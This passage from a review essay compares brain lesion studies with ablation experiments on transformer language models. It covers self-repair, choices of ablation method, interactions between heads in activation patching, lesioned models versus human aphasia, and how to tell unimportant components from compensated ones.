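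At that stage, the head that would later suppress "John" in the 160-million-parameter model gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Its suppression developed as the model's choices recovered. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained version of this head, or its counterpart in two larger models, into the early model, it produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought. The head therefore corrects a mistake that the intact model makes. The order of events doesn't prove that copying caused the suppression to form. Proving that would require preventing the copying during training.

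Other components regulate confidence more generally. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2-small that spreads probability over more tokens and moves the predicted probabilities closer to each token's frequency in text. If such a neuron acts most strongly on confident predictions, an ablation that lowers confidence would also weaken the neuron's effect, and the prediction would change less than expected.

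Ahmad and colleagues take the by-product view furthest, describing self-repair as the passive release of a coupling that already exists. Their dose experiments support this mechanism on one task but don't show where the coupling came from. Training with dropout could also produce a steady, proportional response, so the coupling may still come from damage during training, even though it predates the ablation.

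A by-product could also be general, softening any disturbance of a given size, or specific, replacing the particular information that was lost. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, distinguished these possibilities in an image classifier. They replaced a block's output with its average and compared the damage with that from a scrambled disturbance of the same size in the same place. For single blocks in the smallest model, the two did almost exactly the same small amount of damage. But removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as removing them one at a time did in total, far more than scrambled disturbances of the same blocks could explain. The blocks evidently share information, so the remaining ones can compensate for a missing one. Removing blocks one at a time does too little damage to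 show this.

### Selected function or side effect?

Unlike language models, brains evolved under real damage. Neurons die, synapses often fail to release transmitter, and a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from moment to moment. An animal that lost an ability whenever a few neurons died would be at a disadvantage, so natural selection could have favoured compensation directly.

The efficient-coding theory of Barrett and colleagues predicts that a network optimised only for accuracy and economy will compensate for damage, even though its loss function has no term for damage. A circuit that corrects brief fluctuations in its neurons will also correct part of a permanent loss, so selection may have favoured resistance to noise, with tolerance of cell death as a side effect. Compensation was absent in the cockroach's wind-sensing system, so even if selection favours surviving the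 loss of a neuron, it has not produced compensation everywhere.

Researchers could test where self-repair in language models comes from by training two copies of a model on the same data and regularly disabling a chosen group of heads in one of them. If training on damage produces self-repair, later parts of that copy should become better at compensating for those heads than for similar heads that always worked. The amount of repair in the other copy would show how much arises without deliberate damage. Garg and Beck tested corrupted text instead of disabled heads, and found that their small models tolerated some corruption after training only on intact sequences and much more after training on corrupted ones.

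One test of the by-product view is to remove the mechanism's ordinary use instead. If copy suppression exists to correct bad copying, a model trained on text where copying is rarely a mistake should develop less copy suppression, and so less of the self-repair that comes from it. Testing the natural dropout view would require saving the model every few training steps, finding heads that suddenly failed, and checking whether compensation for those heads improved afterwards.

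Biologists can't rerun the evolution of a brain under different conditions, but they could compare circuits and species. Neurons use a lot of energy, so an efficient code should have only enough redundancy to represent signals accurately despite noise. If circuits that lose neurons more often have more redundancy than their noise levels explain, selection probably favoured tolerance of cell death. If redundancy depends on noise but not on the rate of cell death, compensation is more likely a side effect.

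## Which confounds of brain lesions carry over to transformer ablations?

A lesion study is confounded when something other than the loss of the damaged part's own contribution affects the result. Frozen weights rule out two of the seven confounds in the table below. Two others carry over to transformers largely unchanged, and three carry over in altered form.

| Confound | Does it carry over? | Why |
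|---|---|---|
| Fast compensation | Yes | Later parts receive a different residual stream, so their outputs change at once. Earlier parts can't respond. |
| Gain change through normalization | In altered form | The final normalization enlarges every remaining signal at a position by the same factor, whereas cortical normalization varies between neurons. A researcher can also hold the divisor fixed. |
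| Homeostatic plasticity | No | No weight changes when activity falls. |
| Relearning | No | Practice changes no weights unless somebody retrains the model. |
| Strategy substitution | In altered form | Within one forward pass, a second method can help only if it already runs in parallel. In a longer answer, the model can also read its own mistake and start again. |
| Time of testing | In altered form | Waiting has no effect, but the layers and written tokens between the damage and the measurement do. |
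| Disturbance of intact parts | Yes | Ablation can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. |

Time of testing is the hardest of these confounds to classify. An ablated model doesn't recover with time as an injured songbird does, but the position of the ablated component has a similar effect to the time of testing. Many layers can respond to the loss of an early head, but hardly any can respond to the loss of a head in the last layer. Two heads that contribute equally can therefore get different scores just because they are in different layers.

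### Disturbance of intact parts

Silencing the area Nif ruined a finch's song by depriving HVC, an undamaged area, of the excitation it needed. Neurologists call this kind of remote effect diaschisis.

Ablation can disturb a transformer's later layers in the same way. It can create off-distribution activity, which no normal input would produce and which the later layers weren't trained to handle. If they respond erratically, the ablated component looks more important than it is. If their response happens to favour the right answer, the component looks unnecessary. Rushing and Nanda suspect that many apparent cases of self-repair could be uninteresting side effects of off-distribution activity.

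*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input, and only this effect measures what the ablated component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model into an incoherent state. If a researcher replaces a name mover head's output with its output on a sentence about Alice, the model loses a signal for "Mary" through deletion and gains one for "Alice" through spoofing.

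To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

optimal constant = the value that minimizes the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's

No replacement that ignores the current input does less damage on average than the optimal constant. Such a replacement is either a single constant or a random choice among several, and a random choice can't do less damage on average than its best option. None of these replacements contains information about the current input, so if one does more damage than the optimal constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

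Li and Janson compared the methods on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2-small, using the task with two names. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This causes little spoofing because the replacement fits the surrounding text, but it requires a matching sentence for every input.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
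|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was therefore disruption, not lost information. The choice of method also affected how the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand compared with circuits found by a search algorithm. Under the older methods, the algorithm found circuits with fewer connections that did 84–85% less damage, so the hand-built circuit looked poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage.

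Optimal ablation takes extra computation. *MIB* (2025), which presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, computes each constant by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it for up to 1,000 training steps. Some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might give the model false information. The method also doesn't correct for compensation, because later parts of the model can respond while the constant is being optimized. A component with a perfect backup will therefore still seem unimportant.

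### When the choice of ablation changes the answer

Zero ablation usually exaggerates damage, but it can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested circuits both by removing them and by removing everything else. Removing the circuits gave results within seven percentage points of one another under zero, mean and resample ablation. With everything else removed, the circuits reproduced the model's prediction in 33% of cases under zero ablation, but in only 5% under mean and 3% under resample ablation. Zeroing everything outside a circuit also deletes the components that oppose the prediction, so the prediction's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

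*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar puzzle in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One set of heads preserved about 70% of the model's accuracy when the researchers zeroed all the others, yet zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by less than 6%. The other heads may have carried the same information, or zeroing those other heads may have removed interference. Both explanations are consistent with the two scores.

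In other cases, zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on these problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. General performance fell by about 1% with either method.

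The choice of ablation method can also change the size of an effect without changing which tasks are affected. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons that mattered most for language tasks in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 percentage points with counterfactual ablation but only 6.2 with mean ablation. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than one point in both cases, so both methods support the conclusion that these neurons specialize in language, but they give different estimates of how much the neurons contribute.

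The choice of replacement also affects how well methods for finding important components work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well when the replacements came from other inputs did much worse under zero ablation.

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Taking a replacement from a real input doesn't guarantee natural activity, because the combination may be new. Suppose a model's normal activity is a pair of numbers that always lies within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this eventually happens for almost any shape of normal activity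 if researchers try enough replacements.

An altered network can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units adds the first two input values, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result only if it is above zero.

| Input | Values | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, first example | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
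| Class A, second example | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second example | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, after the intervention | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, which should turn a B into an A. The network outputs A, but only because of a unit that is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would think they had found how the network normally recognizes class A.

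The intervention can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the altered input still produces answer A in most contexts, but a context signal of 0.8 switches the answer to a third class. The same signal is too weak to change the answer for any natural input.

Off-distribution activity is sometimes harmless. If no later layer responds to the unusual part, that part can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and they have no general method for recognizing harmful cases. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activity from its normal range and testing the same intervention in several contexts.

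### Why one head's effect depends on the others

A component's measured effect also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of a model into another. It can test a head in two ways, using a normal sentence about Mary and John and a corrupted version with three unrelated names. The researcher can replace the head's output in the normal run or restore its normal output in the corrupted run:

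removal effect = normal margin − margin after replacing the head's output in the normal run

restoration effect = margin after restoring the head's output in the corrupted run − corrupted margin

interaction = removal effect − restoration effect

If every head added its own amount to the margin, each head's removal and restoration effects would be equal, and the interaction (removal minus restoration) would be zero. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2-small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, had the largest restoration effect, at 2.575. Its removal effect, measured in the normal run, was only 0.294, the twelfth largest, so the interaction was −2.281. We would expect this smaller removal effect if other parts of the model compensate for the head's loss.

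Ranking heads by restoration effect does not fully solve this problem, because it misses other heads. Nine early heads help the model detect that "John" occurs twice. All nine are among the top 26 by removal effect, but only one is by restoration effect. That one, head 5 in layer 5, has a removal effect of 1.082 but a restoration effect of 0.020. Restoring these heads has little effect because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name, and later heads can use the restored signal only if other heads are active too.

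Another possible fix is to make the two sentences more alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in everything that bypasses the head) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

The interaction depends on curvature, which is how far the later computation departs from a straight-line response, so a perfectly linear computation has no interaction. Using similar sentences makes both changes small, which reduces the interaction. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, the rank correlation between removal and restoration effects was 0.919, compared with 0.509 for unrelated names. But a swapped sentence still has a repeated name, so replacing the activity of heads that detect repetition changes little. Head 5 in layer 5, which ranked second by removal effect with unrelated names,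 dropped out of the top 26, so the swap also removed the evidence that this head matters.

Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit was intact, the other 118 heads improved the model's performance, and ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44. After the circuit was ablated, they shifted the model's output towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raised the margin by 1.08.

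For two components, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. A positive value suggests overlapping functions. On a task where GPT-2-small must complete a date range with a later year, ablating the second MLP layer alone impaired performance by 0.374, ablating the third alone by 0.517, and ablating both by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Both layers are near the start of the model, where direct effects provide little evidence about compensation. A negative value can mean that the components form a chain. Removing either one breaks it, so adding their separate effects counts part of the loss twice.

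A backup head can't be identified from its interaction with the rest of the model alone. When the researchers ablated the name movers, the removal effects of three known backup heads barely changed, even though these heads had negative interactions, like the name movers. The removal effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction was close to zero. To find out which heads depend on which others, researchers have to remove them together.

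### Do damaged language models fail like people with aphasia?

Aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, allows a direct test of the analogy between lesions and ablations because researchers can score people and models for the same symptoms. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. They collected 112,426 responses from five models with about 1 billion parameters each. For comparison, they used 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored both sets of responses.

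| Symptom | AphasiaBank responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic content | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in models than in people. In a smaller set that human experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in models. The pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome appeared in 50 of 306 human texts and none of 255 model texts. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of aphasia than another, as earlier studies had reported, but the differences from human aphasia were much larger.

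Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia syndromes depend heavily on how the brain learns and processes language, and are not what any damaged language system would produce. Their data fit this view, but other differences between the models and people with aphasia could also contribute. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition loops, and the repeated text then became part of their input. People with aphasia may also have had time to relearn and to find new ways of expressing themselves. Zeroing the weights is a less likely cause, because replacing them with their average gave very similar results.

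A narrower test found a closer match. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged models that can name pictures and compared their errors with those of patients with aphasia. Adding graded noise reproduced the patients' error patterns better than zeroing units did. The results with noise also depended less on which units the researchers chose, varying by 5.3%, compared with 23.6% for zeroing. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a model could make the same mix of errors as a patient when naming single pictures and still produce very different connected text.

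In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablating any single layer. But zeroing a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix across several layers at once caused repetition loops in 41% of responses. The absence of symptoms after single-layer ablation could mean either that the ablated layer was unimportant or that other layers compensated for its loss.

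### Telling unimportant parts from compensated ones

The smallest example of this problem has three components. The output is 1 if A or B supplies a signal, and C does nothing.

| Components removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Ablating A, B, or C alone has no effect, so A and B look as useless as C until a researcher ablates A and B together. Edin and colleagues found a similar pattern in attention scores.

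To remove parts jointly, a researcher has to know which ones to combine. GPT-2-small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ groups. Conditional co-ablation narrows the search by starting from a chosen set of heads. Removing more parts also disturbs the model more, so a large joint effect needs a control for the size of the disturbance, like the scrambled disturbances that Kousar and Zia used in their image classifier.

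Joint removal still doesn't show whether B responded to the loss of A. B might supply the signal all the time or only when A is missing, and either case would produce the results in the table. A researcher can distinguish them by removing A while freezing B at its output from the intact run. If the network's output stays at 1, B was already supplying the signal and the network was redundant. If the output drops to 0, B supplies the signal only when A is missing, so it was compensating.

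Freezing the normalization divisor isolates the effect of rescaling in the same way. Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which changes what a component sends along a chosen route and leaves its other connections alone. All of these methods still disturb the model. For example, the model never produces a frozen backup alongside a missing primary component by itself.

Weakening A in small steps keeps the model closer to its normal activity, but the output still stays at 1 for as long as B can supply the signal. At each step, the researcher also has to measure B's response, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their doses, or test how much B matters.

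In 2004, Alon Keinan and colleagues proposed averaging over combinations, using the Shapley value from game theory. The method removes the components one by one in every possible order, then averages the loss each one causes across those orders. In the example, removing A causes no loss if B is still present and a loss of 1 if B is already gone. A and B therefore each get a value of 0.5, and C gets 0. The values add up to 1, the loss from removing everything.

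A Shapley value can't show why a component matters. If the output requires both A and B, removing whichever comes first causes the whole loss, so each averages 0.5 across the two orders. Each also averages 0.5 if either component is enough. Single ablations distinguish the two cases, since each has an effect of 1 when both components are necessary and 0 when either is enough.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Treating the circuit in GPT-2-small and the other 118 heads as two components gives the circuit a Shapley value of about 3.5 and the other heads about 0.2. That 0.2 is the average of a benefit of 1.44 when the circuit is present and a harm of 1.08 when it is absent. The 1.44 is the better measure of what these heads do in the intact model, because the circuit is present there.

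### Which designs work in a brain?

Neuroscientists can remove parts jointly, as in the experiments that destroyed both the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. They can also grade an intervention by varying the dose of a drug or the strength of a light, though neurons near the source receive more of the drug or light. They can average over combinations of inactivated areas by using reversible methods, and Keinan and colleagues demonstrated their approach partly on data from such methods. But ten areas have 1,024 combinations, and each needs enough trials to measure behaviour. Spreading the trials over many days gives the animal time to learn.

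Neuroscientists have no close equivalent to freezing. They would have to know what each neuron would have done on the same trial without the damage, then force it to do exactly that. The nearest substitute is to silence the area suspected of compensating, as O'Shea and colleagues did with the right premotor cortex. But silencing also removes whatever that area contributed before the damage, so it can't isolate the change in the area's activity. Neuroscientists also can't hold cortical normalization fixed. Drugs that block inhibition reduce some of the suppression involved in normalization, but they also unmask latent inputs and change how neurons respond in other ways.
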